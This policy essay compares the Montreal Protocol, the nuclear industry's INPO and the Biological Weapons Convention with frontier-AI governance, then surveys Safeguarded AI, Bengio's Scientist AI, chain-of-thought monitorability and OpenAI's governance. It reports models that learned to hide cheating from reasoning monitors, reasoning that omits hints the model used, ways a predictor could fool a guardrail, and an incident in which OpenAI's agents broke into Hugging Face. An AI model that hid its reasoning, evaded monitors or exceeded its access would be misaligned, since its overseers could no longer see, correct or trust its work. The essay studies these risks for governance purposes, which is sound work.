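Without the ban, joining always leaves a country 3 worse off, so nobody joins and each country gets 0 when it could have had 17. With the ban, once seven countries have joined, another country would lose seven trading partners by staying out but only three by joining. That difference of 4 outweighs the 3 it would save by staying out, so the remaining countries want to join too.

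With six members or fewer, though, a country still does better by staying out, and with fewer than five the ban makes joining even less attractive than before. The ban therefore turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance problem, in which countries join if they expect enough others to. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) reaches the same conclusion about linking trade to a global public good, which at best creates a coordination game. The Protocol had a provision suited to such a game, under which it would take effect only when at least eleven parties, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption in 1986, had ratified it. The United States ratified in April 1988. Britain, the European Economic Community and several of its other members followed on 16 December, two weeks before the treaty took effect.

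A threat to stop trading works only if members would carry it out. Barrett thinks they would have, because keeping out foreign CFCs would also prevent leakage, and he reports that the threat alone was enough. He contrasts this with the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, under which a country that exceeded its limit was supposed to make up the excess, plus 30%, in the next period. But the country also had to agree to its limit for that period, so it could demand a generous one and escape the penalty. Canada was about 30% over its target in 2005.

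Poorer countries needed money as well as a threat. From 1990 the richer parties paid into a Multilateral Fund, which covers the extra costs that developing countries incur by complying. Contributions had reached nearly $5.1 billion by May 2023, according to the United Nations Environment Programme's *Facts and figures on ozone protection*. If the money falls short, a developing country can notify the other parties that it cannot comply, and they suspend non-compliance proceedings against it until they have considered the case. Barrett sees payment and punishment as complements. In Inside Climate News's *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, he said that a deal to pay India to give up coal would also have needed a penalty like Montreal's trade barrier.

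The treaty also had favourable conditions. Barrett acknowledges that replacing CFCs cost little compared with the skin cancers it prevented, and that the companies making CFCs were best placed to make the substitutes. DuPont, the largest producer, had cut back its search for substitutes in the early 1980s, when there was little prospect of regulation that would create demand for them, but in 1986 it came out in favour of an international limit. Much like AI developers in 2026, it asked for a common rule while it went on selling the product, but DuPont could expect to profit from the rule by selling substitutes. Some of the substitutes, hydrofluorocarbons, spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, and the parties had to add them to the treaty in 2016.

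By UNEP's count, the parties have phased out 99% of ozone-depleting substances. In 2009 the Protocol and its parent convention became the first treaties in UN history to achieve universal ratification (United Nations, 2025). The ozone layer is recovering much more slowly, because old CFCs stay in the air for decades. The 2026 Antarctic ozone hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, according to ABC Audio's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). NOAA (2026), the US agency for oceans and the atmosphere, attributes the hole's size to this year's weather and considers the long-term recovery on track. Without the fall in ozone-depleting chemicals since 2000, the hole could have been one to two million square miles larger than the 10.5 million it reached.

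Breaches of the Montreal Protocol were harder to detect than the treaty's success suggests. Governments report their own production and trade, up to nine months after the end of each year. Scientists can check those reports against concentrations in the atmosphere, which no government controls. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, although governments were reporting almost no production. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the authorities there cracked down.

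The rules were also hard to loosen. No party could attach reservations, and the cut to 50% would happen automatically unless two-thirds of the parties voting, representing two-thirds of consumption, decided otherwise. Parties could vote by a two-thirds majority to adjust the limits on chemicals already covered, and the result bound even those who voted against it. A government could still withdraw, but it would then face the trade ban on non-parties.

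### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

On 28 March 1979 a stuck valve and a series of operator errors caused a partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had mishandled the same kind of valve failure eighteen months earlier, but the lesson had not reached Three Mile Island. American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979 to set common standards and check that each plant met them. INPO's *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture* describes the accident as the industry's "first significant wake-up call".

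The standard account is *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees. Drawing on well over a hundred interviews, Rees describes appalling safety practices before the accident and a dramatic improvement after it, and he credits INPO as a powerful force for change. The title refers to the utilities' belief that another serious accident at any plant could turn the public and the government against all of them. They had already seen many plants cancelled. In a 2015 talk, *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*, Ellis, a former head of INPO, counts 237 plants ordered between 1965 and 1978 and 97 cancelled, though orders had begun to fall through before the accident because of rising costs and slower growth in demand.

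Liability law also gave the companies a financial stake in each other's safety. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if one reactor has a large accident, the owners of all the others have to contribute to the damages. Jack Devanney, who writes an opinion newsletter on nuclear power, calls this a "suicide pact" and thinks it explains why the industry moved so fast. But the contribution was then at most $5 million per reactor, which a utility could afford, so fear of being shut down was probably the stronger motive.

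INPO visits each plant about every two years. Its teams include experienced staff from other utilities, who watch operators at work and know where to look for problems. It grades the plant from 1 to 5 and shares the grades with the companies' chief executives, but not with the public. A poor grade embarrasses a chief executive in front of peers who understand what it means. It also raises the company's premiums, because the utilities' mutual insurer considers INPO's grades when setting them. Membership is voluntary in theory, but Devanney says a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. The economists Wolak and Taylor, who compare nuclear power with banking, credit INPO with comprehensive monitoring and strong incentives to reduce risk.

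The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania showed the limits of peer pressure. INPO criticised its management for years with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on shift. INPO then wrote to the company's board blaming senior management, and the top executives soon left. INPO could say what was wrong in more detail than the NRC, but it had no power to close a plant, and the company took its warnings seriously only after the NRC shut Peach Bottom down.

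In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse discovered that acid had eaten almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The damage had built up over years, and neither INPO nor the NRC had caught it. The NRC's own inspector general found that the agency had let the owner postpone an inspection largely to spare the company's finances. Mark Cooper's *Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Economics*, written after the Fukushima disaster of 2011, lists the failure of voluntary self-regulation and perverse commercial incentives among the problems of nuclear safety. Because INPO's grades are confidential, outsiders can't check whether it is as strict as it says, which makes such criticism hard to answer.

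INPO therefore bound every American operator, could monitor each one, and could impose real but modest penalties. Its weakness was that the companies it inspected also funded it and sat on its board, so they could loosen its rules. The NRC's separate legal powers limited how far they could loosen them.

It is less clear how far INPO restrained competitors, because its members hardly competed. Most American utilities in 1979 had a local monopoly and could pass many of their costs on to customers, so they lost no business by teaching each other how to run a plant safely. Greater care could also raise profits, since a plant with fewer breakdowns sells more electricity. American reactors produced about 56% of their potential output in 1980 and 88% in 2000, though INPO was not the only cause of that increase, because ownership and electricity markets also changed.

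### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that peaceful purposes don't justify. Whitehair and Brugger's *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* points out that the convention has no verification measures. A state that suspects a breach can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto any action against itself. The negotiators accepted this partly because many governments thought such weapons had little military use. The United States had given up its own in 1969.

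The Soviet government, one of the treaty's three sponsors, did not share that view. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise but worked on weapons using anthrax, plague and smallpox. The wider programme employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The authorities blamed tainted meat. American officials suspected the truth but couldn't prove it, and the programme kept growing. Western governments learned its scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

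Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who moved to the United States, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were running a secret programme too. He changed his mind after visiting former American weapons sites in 1991. This is one man's account, and he had reasons to justify himself, but it is what we would expect in an assurance game when neither side can see what the other is doing.

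An article from the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that favours such treaties, argues that giving other states the right to demand an inspection might have slowed the Soviet build-up. Moscow would have had to breach the treaty openly to keep inspectors out, which would have drawn attention to the programme. This seems plausible. Inspectors might not have found a weapon, but a refusal to admit them would have been much stronger evidence than a rumour about bad meat.

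Governments later tried to add inspections through a legally binding protocol, which a body called the Ad Hoc Group negotiated from 1995. Its mandate, which Dando and Whitby (2025) quote, was for measures that were reliable but "as non-intrusive as possible". Those aims conflict, because the equipment that makes vaccines can also make weapons, and a small laboratory can hold the essential parts of a weapons programme. An inspection thorough enough to catch a cheat would also reveal a lot about an honest drug company.

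The United States rejected the draft protocol on 25 July 2001. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, said it would "not improve our ability to verify compliance" and would put national security and confidential business information at risk, according to International Information Programs' *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would "Not Achieve its Objectives"* (2001). More than 50 of the roughly 55 participating states had just backed the chairman's text as the basis for a deal, according to Pearson, Dando and Sims in *Compounding the Error in Rejecting the Composite Protocol*. Supporters admitted that the draft had flaws but thought it struck a reasonable balance between intrusion and secrecy, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation. Some wanted to go ahead without the United States, but the chairman, Tibor Tóth, decided there was no point because the country had one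 of the world's largest biotechnology industries.

The talks ended on 18 August without even an agreed final report (Rissanen 2001, *A Turning Point to Nowhere*). In December the United States proposed abolishing the group, and the chairman of the treaty's review conference suspended the meeting for a year to prevent outright failure, according to NTI. The US objection to the draft had some merit, since even frequent inspections could miss a small hidden programme. But the United States was comparing the draft with reliable verification, which nobody was offering, and the result was no inspections of any kind.

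The Biological Weapons Convention is as legally binding as the Montreal Protocol. The Soviet government never needed to loosen the Convention's rules, because it could break them without other countries being able to prove it, and proof would have brought no automatic penalty.

### How much carries over to frontier AI

Frontier AI has few large producers, as the CFC industry did, so a rule could cover much of the industry with few signatures, and a treaty could wait to take effect until enough countries had joined. But having so few producers also gives each of them something close to a veto. There would be no point in proceeding without the United States or China, just as Tóth saw no point in proceeding without the American biotechnology industry.

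Trade measures would need some adapting, because customs officers can't stop someone downloading an open model the way they can stop a tank of CFCs. Montreal's parties considered banning products made with CFCs but no longer containing any. Experts judged this unworkable, and identifying software or research produced with a forbidden AI system would be harder still. Denying access to advanced chips would be closer to Montreal's trade ban, since chips are physical goods.

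AI developers also share a reputation, though less completely than nuclear operators did. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they raised doubts about every company building similar systems. But the incident also gave OpenAI's customers a reason to try Claude, whereas a household in Pennsylvania couldn't respond to Three Mile Island by switching to a safer utility. AI developers can therefore gain from a rival's accident, as long as it isn't bad enough to make the government crack down on all of them. They also have more to hide from each other, so an INPO for AI could not easily send one company's engineers to inspect another's training methods. It would need independent evaluators and a regulator with the power to stop a developer that ignored the evaluators.

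The speed of AI development is a bigger difference. Montreal's parties must review their controls at least every four years, and governments have nine months after the year ends to report their figures. That was fast enough for chemicals whose composition never changes, but a frontier model could be out of date before anyone reported on it. A body that supervised AI would need the power to change technical rules within weeks, and voting thresholds similar to Montreal's to stop its members from using that power to weaken the rules.

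The hardest part to copy for AI is the private gain that companies got from restraint. CFC makers could sell replacements, and utilities could earn more from plants that broke down less often. A frontier developer that slows down gives up sales of its next model and has nothing comparable to sell instead. If it could build a safer kind of AI that customers wanted almost as much, a common limit might help its business, as the limit on CFCs helped DuPont's.

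## Research programmes for less opaque AI: Safeguarded AI, Scientist AI and readable reasoning

AI that people could check or understand may be scarce because companies see little prospect of selling it, as was once the case with CFC substitutes. It may also be scarce because nobody yet knows how to build it. It matters which explanation is right, because public money and rules can create a market for such AI but can't guarantee that anyone will discover how to build it.

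A large neural network is opaque because nobody writes its rules. Engineers choose a design and a training method, and training adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs score well. Each number contributes to many unrelated tasks, and each task uses many numbers, so a developer can read every number and still not know why the system gave a particular answer. This technique is called deep learning. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal who helped pioneer it, told TIME that it is "more like growing a plant or animal" than writing software (*The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*).

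All the approaches described here leave the network's internal workings opaque. Safeguarded AI researchers try to prove that a network's outputs stay within safe limits, and Bengio's group, which proposes Scientist AI, wants to train networks for a different purpose. Frontier developers can read the reasoning their models write down, though it may not stay readable.

### Safeguarded AI: proofs around an opaque system

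David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a way to obtain safety guarantees for AI systems that remain opaque in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They call a system guaranteed safe if it comes with a quantitative guarantee built from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and the specification states what must not happen. The verifier proves that the system meets the specification in that model, or puts a reliable upper limit on the chance that it doesn't.

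Take an invented example, a neural network that controls the pump of a water tank. In the world model, the pump adds between 0 and 10 litres a minute and households draw between 2 and 6. The specification requires the tank to hold between 10 and 90 litres. If it holds *x* litres and the network sets the pump to *u*, a minute later it will hold at most *x* + *u* − 2 and at least *x* + *u* − 6. The tank therefore stays within its limits if

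16 − *x* ≤ *u* ≤ 92 − *x*.

The verifier has to prove that the network's setting meets this condition at every level from 10 to 90 litres. At 85 litres, for instance, the pump may add at most 7, and at 12 litres it must add at least 4. If the proof succeeds and the tank starts within its limits, it stays within them, even if the network's internal arithmetic is too hard to understand.

The guarantee covers only what the world model allows for. If a burst main drains 20 litres a minute and the model doesn't allow for it, the tank can run dry even though the proof contains no mistake. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want world models to allow for more than is likely to happen, where feasible. That is manageable for a tank, but for a general-purpose assistant that advises millions of people, someone would have to model the people and define harm to them mathematically, and nobody knows how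 to do that.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of high-risk research, put Dalrymple in charge of its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. According to Ammann's revised programme thesis in *Safeguarded AI*, the original plan in early 2024 was to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through "gatekeepers", systems that release an AI's output only after verifying it.

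ARIA has since dropped much of that plan. In late 2025 it cancelled an £18 million strand that would have paid a non-profit to develop the necessary machine learning, and put the money into mathematical tools. Dalrymple said in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he would probably have chosen none of the applicants, because he now expected many of the capabilities to arrive by default. ARIA also cancelled a second round of projects in physical industries and turned to cybersecurity. It had assumed that high-risk AI might not become openly available, a hypothesis that the programme's main page, *Safeguarded AI*, now describes as falsified. Nora Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple as director, says that international agreement on gatekeepers has also become less likely.

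The programme has so far produced mostly mathematics and early prototypes. ARIA lists 22 funded theory projects, and the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) mentions nine application teams. One group interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and modelled those chains mathematically. In its latest round, ARIA gave £22 million to eight projects that will use AI to help prove that production software and hardware are secure. The programme ends in late 2027, and ARIA has not announced a frontier system that works behind a gatekeeper.

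ARIA called off the main demonstration before anyone could try it, so we still don't know whether gatekeepers work. Dalrymple's reasons were that commercial AI had improved faster than he expected and that a small team could add little to it. Money may not have been the main obstacle, though the programme's £59 million is roughly what the four biggest data-centre builders together spend on capital projects in an hour.

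### Scientist AI: a predictor without goals

Bengio thinks the problem is that developers train AI to have goals. They first train models to imitate human writing, which may give the models human drives such as self-preservation, and then reward them for results. In an interview with CBS News, *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, he compared this to rewarding drivers for arriving early and placing speed detectors along the highway. The drivers learn where the detectors are and slow down only there.

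In June 2025 Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero, a Montreal non-profit, to build what he calls Scientist AI, a system that predicts what will happen but has no stake in the outcome. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes that, before training, software would rewrite the training data to separate facts from claims. If a builder writes that a bridge is safe, the software would record the statement as the builder's claim, with its source and date, without marking it true or false. Only direct measurements, executed computations and proven statements would count as facts.

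The predictor would then learn to estimate how likely statements are, given all this evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of bridges like this one are safe, and that builders call a bridge safe 99% of the time when it is and 80% of the time when it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the builder's claim raises the probability that the bridge is safe from 90% to only about 92%. A model that had learned to imitate builders would just say that the bridge was safe.

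Training must also be what Bengio and colleagues call consequence-invariant, meaning that developers never reward a predictor for what happens after it gives an answer. This rules out reinforcement learning that rewards a system for changing the world, which developers rely on to make AI agents, systems that plan and act for themselves. If a user needs something done, separate code that people can audit would use the predictor to estimate how much the action would raise the odds of harm compared with doing nothing, then either take the action or block it. Suppose the code blocks any action that more than triples those odds. If harm is 1% likely without the action and 2% likely with it, the odds roughly double and the code takes the action. If harm is 5% likely with the action, the odds rise more than fivefold and the code blocks it.

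The safety argument is that training is unlikely to produce a deceptive predictor by accident. To get a dangerous plan past the guardrail, a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. If the plan needed twenty false answers and each had an independent one-in-ten chance of occurring, the chance of getting all twenty would be one in 10²⁰. Bengio and colleagues prove a more general bound that doesn't require independence, but it assumes that dangerous predictors are rare among those that training might produce. They argue that this is so but haven't measured how rare such predictors are. The assumption could fail if errors share a cause, which seems possible in a neural network because the same internal features affect many answers.

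Bengio and colleagues acknowledge several other gaps. They set requirements for separating facts from claims but offer no complete algorithm for doing it. Their guarantee doesn't cover misuse or honest mistakes. It also measures danger by what the data make probable, so a hazard missing from the data could go unnoticed. Someone could also build the predictor into an agent, whose other parts would need their own safeguards.

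LawZero hasn't yet released a Scientist AI. Its research page lists theoretical papers and an experiment in which open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters detected when researchers had disturbed their internal activity. *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) describes a visit in July, when about 40 people worked there. They first aimed to build a guardrail for other companies' models and hadn't decided what product to sell eventually. Bengio told CBS News in late November that LawZero had shifted towards shorter-term goals, because he now expected serious trouble to come sooner.

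LawZero started with $30 million. SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025) reported that this would last about 18 months, which is until roughly now. By August 2025 LawZero had more than $35 million, according to *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research* (Hemmadi, 2025). In February 2026 Canada signed a letter of intent to become a "meaningful backer", The Logic reported in *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand*, but no amount was public. In July the chipmaker Nvidia donated computing resources, LawZero (2026) announced.

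These sums can pay for research but not for a frontier model. Bengio says in TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* that a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. He plans to prove the method at a small scale and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to fund a large-scale version, but LawZero has so far done neither.

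Bengio blames the lack of interest elsewhere on pressure to earn quick profits and cut costs, which he says leads the top companies to keep working on agents, according to Infobae's *Uno de los 'padrinos de la IA' afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026). That is probably part of the explanation, but even a company without competitors would hesitate to commit to a design that lacks an algorithm for one of its main steps.

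### Readable reasoning

Incentives matter more for a kind of transparency that developers already have. Reasoning models work through a problem in words before they answer, and this written "chain of thought" sometimes reveals a plan to cheat. Developers trained models to write out their steps because this helped the models solve harder problems, not as a safety feature.

In July 2025 researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations urged developers to keep their models' reasoning readable. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) calls this readability a fragile opportunity and asks developers to measure it, publish the results and take them into account when they train and release models. Bengio, Pachocki and Hubinger were among the co-authors.

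A developer could lose this readability without meaning to. If training rewards only correct answers, models may drift into a shorthand that people can't read but that works just as well. If training also punishes suspicious thoughts, models may learn to hide them. When Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) penalised a model for writing about cheating on programming tasks, with enough training it kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. A developer might also choose to have models reason without words. Researchers at Meta showed in 2024 that a small model could reason by passing numbers back to itself. If this became more efficient than written reasoning at a large scale, companies would have a strong reason to adopt it.

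Readable reasoning is also incomplete. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints about the answer to test questions and checked whether models' written reasoning mentioned the hints they used. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did so in about a quarter of the cases where it used one. A long plan is harder to carry out without writing anything down, so monitoring a model's reasoning probably works better for catching elaborate misconduct than for explaining a single answer.

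In 2026, OpenAI found that its reasoning models were poor at disguising their reasoning even when told to, which suggests monitors can still learn something from it. Anthropic disclosed the same year that errors had exposed some models' reasoning to the system that scored them in training, which risks teaching models to write reasoning that scores well. A company can therefore make its models' reasoning less readable by accident.

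Readable reasoning is a shared good, like a slower pace of development, because every developer benefits if its rivals can detect a dangerous model before it causes an accident. For now, a developer seems to give up little by keeping reasoning readable, since this also helps engineers fix their own models. But outsiders would find it hard to check whether a company had kept a promise to do so. OpenAI has hidden its models' raw reasoning from customers since 2024, partly for competitive reasons, so mostly only people inside the company can read it.

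### How a worse technology can win

The economist W. Brian Arthur showed in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) how a technology can win even when an alternative would have served everyone better. Many technologies improve as more people adopt them, because users gain experience and suppliers build tools around them. If each adopter considers only what works best today, an early lead can become permanent.

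Suppose deep learning is worth 10 to its first adopter and gains 1 with each further adoption, and suppose checkable AI is worth 6 to its first adopter. The numbers below, again invented, show what each technology would be worth to the next adopter if every earlier adopter had chosen it.

| Earlier adopters of that technology | Deep learning | Checkable AI that gains 3 per adoption | Checkable AI that gains 0.5 per adoption |
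|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 11 | 9 | 6.5 |
| 5 | 15 | 21 | 8.5 |
| 10 | 20 | 36 | 11 |

The first adopter chooses deep learning, which makes it more attractive to the second, and so on. After ten adoptions, deep learning is worth 20. If checkable AI gains 3 per adoption, this is a bad outcome, because checkable AI would have been worth 36 after the same number of adoptions. If it gains only 0.5, the adopters chose correctly. They make the same choices in both cases, so we can't tell which case we are in from deep learning's success alone.

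Intervening early is much cheaper. With gains of 3, a government could have started adoption of checkable AI by paying the first adopter 4 and the second 1, and the third would then have chosen it without payment. Once ten people have adopted deep learning, the government would have to pay five adopters 40 in total (14, 11, 8, 5 and 2). With gains of 0.5, it would at that point have to pay 28 adopters a total of 203, just to match what deep learning already offered.

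Arthur's fuller model adds chance. Two kinds of adopters with opposite tastes arrive in random order, and a chance run of one kind gives their preferred technology a lead. Once the lead is large enough, even people who would otherwise prefer the alternative choose the leading technology.

Sara Hooker (2020) applied a similar idea to AI in *The Hardware Lottery*. She argues that a research idea can succeed because it suits the available chips and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals. Neural networks had little success for decades on processors that handled one instruction at a time. They improved rapidly when researchers ran them on graphics chips, which do many simple calculations at once and which companies had developed for video games. Hooker notes that in 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats, and that a year later another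 team did similar work with two processors and four graphics chips. Chip makers have since designed their products around neural networks, so an idea that needs a different kind of calculation is at a greater disadvantage than it would have been in 2012.

### The case that deep learning won on merit

Deep learning was once an outsider approach itself. In the 2012 ImageNet competition, in which programs label photographs, a neural network trained on two gaming graphics cards had an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. The other entrants used specialised methods that had taken years to develop, and researchers abandoned those methods within a few years. It was lucky that suitable chips had already been developed for gaming, but nobody had to subsidise neural networks to win over a reluctant market. Academic researchers, who have no customers to lose, switched as readily as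 companies did.

Investors will also fund a departure from the mainstream if they expect it to work. Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) reports that LeCun, who doubts that language models can reach human-level intelligence, raised $1.03 billion for a company less than three months old. But LeCun is promising investors more capable AI, whereas LawZero, with about $35 million, mainly promises safer AI. The gap suggests that investors are much more willing to fund a new approach to capability than to safety, though LawZero's non-profit status also limits whom it can ask for money.

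Companies pay for formal proofs where mistakes are expensive and the method works. After a flaw in its Pentium chip's division circuit cost Intel $475 million in 1994, the company used formal proofs much more on its arithmetic circuits. Arm took part in a publicly funded British programme in which researchers proved key security properties of an experimental chip design, as Light Blue Touchpaper's *Formal CHERI* (2022) describes. A flaw in the design would have affected every chip made to it and probably could not have been fixed afterwards.

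Formal verification has been too expensive for most software. Ammann notes in SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* that verifying the 9,300 lines of seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years. AI is now reducing the cost quickly. On a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications, ordinary models produced verified code for 82% of the tasks in one proof language, 44% in another and 27% in a third. Someone must still write a specification that captures what people need, which Ammann says remains hard.

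Competition may even lead frontier companies to improve automated proof. Dalrymple says they want difficult new tasks for training their models, and a proof checker is harder to fool than a set of tests because the proof must cover every case. Better automated proof would make AI-written software more trustworthy, but the AI that wrote it would be as opaque as before.

### What would settle it, and what governments could do

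The most direct test would be to train a Scientist AI and an ordinary model on the same budget at several sizes. If the Scientist AI started behind but closed the gap as researchers improved its tools, that would suggest lock-in explains the shortage of such systems. If it fell further behind at each larger size, technical difficulty would be the better explanation. LawZero could run a small version of this test with its donated computing power, once it has a working way to separate facts from claims.

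Machine-checked code offers a quicker test of whether expense is the obstacle. If it is, more companies should buy proofs that their code is correct as those proofs get cheaper. If proofs became nearly free and companies still shipped unproven software, the problem would be that customers, rather than sellers, bear most of the losses from faulty code.

On present evidence, technical difficulty explains more of the lack of guaranteed safe general-purpose AI than competitive pressure does, because nobody can write the world model or the specification it requires. Either could be holding back Scientist AI, which lacks both a necessary algorithm and the money to try one at scale. If readable reasoning disappears, technical difficulty won't be a good explanation, because developers already have models that reason readably.

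Public funders should spend differently under each explanation. If the problem is difficulty, they should back many small projects, since nobody knows which will succeed. The UK's Alignment Project does this, with about £27 million for about 60 projects, an average of about £450,000 each, according to DSIT's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. If the problem is lock-in, grants that small will have no effect, and funders would do better to concentrate their money on one or two alternatives until those can attract users without support.

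Procurement is best suited to overcoming lock-in, because a government can be the early adopter that the market lacks. Britain has a £180 million scheme for buying from young AI companies, but its first contracts went to a firm that integrates military AI and one that makes computing cheaper, according to the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs*. The scheme could reserve a share of its money for software that comes with machine-checked proofs. It couldn't usefully demand a proof that a chatbot is harmless, since no one could supply one.

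Liability would raise the cost of opaque systems for everyone who sells them. In the numerical example, damages that reduced the value of deep learning by 5 would cut the subsidy needed after ten adoptions from 40 to 18. If checkable AI isn't feasible, liability would instead push companies towards narrower or more cautious uses, which might still be worthwhile. Patriquin reports that major insurers have balked at covering losses caused by AI. This gives companies a reason to seek better evidence of safety, if courts or statutes make those companies pay for the harm.

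Governments can protect readable reasoning without waiting for a breakthrough. Arthur's model suggests that keeping it would be much cheaper than restoring it after companies had built their products and chips around something else. A rule for all developers could forbid them to reward or punish the content of a model's reasoning, and require them to report any loss of readability before releasing a model. An embedded evaluator would have to check the training records, because a model that has learned to hide its intentions can still write readable prose.

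## OpenAI: a non-profit in control of a commercial developer

Public money and legal rules act on a developer from outside, but OpenAI's founders tried to restrain the company from within by putting a non-profit with a public mission in charge. The non-profit still formally controls OpenAI, but OpenAI has dropped or weakened several of the limits that once came with that control, usually when it needed more capital.

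### From charity to capped profit

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a Delaware non-profit corporation. Its founders, among them Sam Altman and Elon Musk, announced $1 billion in pledges and wanted to do research without having to earn a return. OpenAI had no shareholders who could overrule its board for the sake of profit. The board answered only to the courts and the attorneys general who supervise charities. Delaware's attorney general represents a non-profit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

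In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI warned that the last stage of AGI development could become a race that left no time for safety precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, this promise amounts to lowering the enmity between teams, which weakens their incentive to skimp on safety.

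But OpenAI alone would judge whether a rival was safety-conscious and how close it was to building AGI, and the Charter gave rivals no way to enforce the promise. OpenAI also committed itself to staying at the cutting edge because it thought advocacy without technical leadership would achieve too little, and a company that believes this will rarely conclude that a rival deserves its help.

Leading AI development was expensive, and donors had provided only a fraction of the $1 billion. In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced that it would need billions of dollars for computing and staff, and created a for-profit company, OpenAI LP, to raise the money. The non-profit's board controlled the new company. Investors and employees signed agreements that the Charter came first, even at the expense of their stakes. Only a minority of directors could hold a stake, and only directors without one could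 vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. The board could therefore refuse to pay investors, who had no comparable power over the board.

OpenAI also capped investors' returns, at 100 times their investment in the first round, and anything above the cap went to the non-profit. TechCrunch pointed out at the time that a $10 million investment would reach the cap only after returning $1 billion. OpenAI negotiated later caps with each investor, and Altman said in 2021 that they were in single digits by then, according to an online post, *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*. The table shows how the returns on a $10 million investment would be split under the first cap and under an illustrative cap of 6 times.

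| Total return on the stake | 100× cap: investor | 100× cap: non-profit | 6× cap: investor | 6× cap: non-profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $50 million | 0 | $50 million | 0 |
| $1 billion | $1 billion | 0 | $60 million | $940 million |
| $3 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion | $60 million | $2.94 billion |

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* said that the cap removed the incentive to pursue unlimited profit and risk deploying something catastrophic. The cap could do that only for investors who had already reached it. Until then, every extra dollar went to the investor, so a 100× cap left the pressure to grow intact until OpenAI had succeeded on an extraordinary scale. OpenAI then loosened the cap. *The Economist* reported in 2023 that it would rise by 20% a year from 2025, doubling in just under four years.

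### The board dismisses Altman and has to take him back

On 17 November 2023, four of the non-profit board's six directors, Ilya Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him from the board, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. They also removed Greg Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board and no vote.

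Within three days, Microsoft offered to hire Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to join them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman, signed it too. Many employees had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion. The directors reportedly approached Anthropic about a merger, which it declined. Late on 21 November they agreed to bring Altman back as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed on with two new directors. A law firm that reviewed the events later concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. He rejoined the board in March 2024.

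The directors lost, although nobody legally overruled them, because they controlled an organization whose most valuable asset, its staff, could leave. If the staff had gone to Microsoft, much the same team would have continued much the same work under an owner with no duty to the Charter. Holding out might therefore have served the mission worse than giving in.

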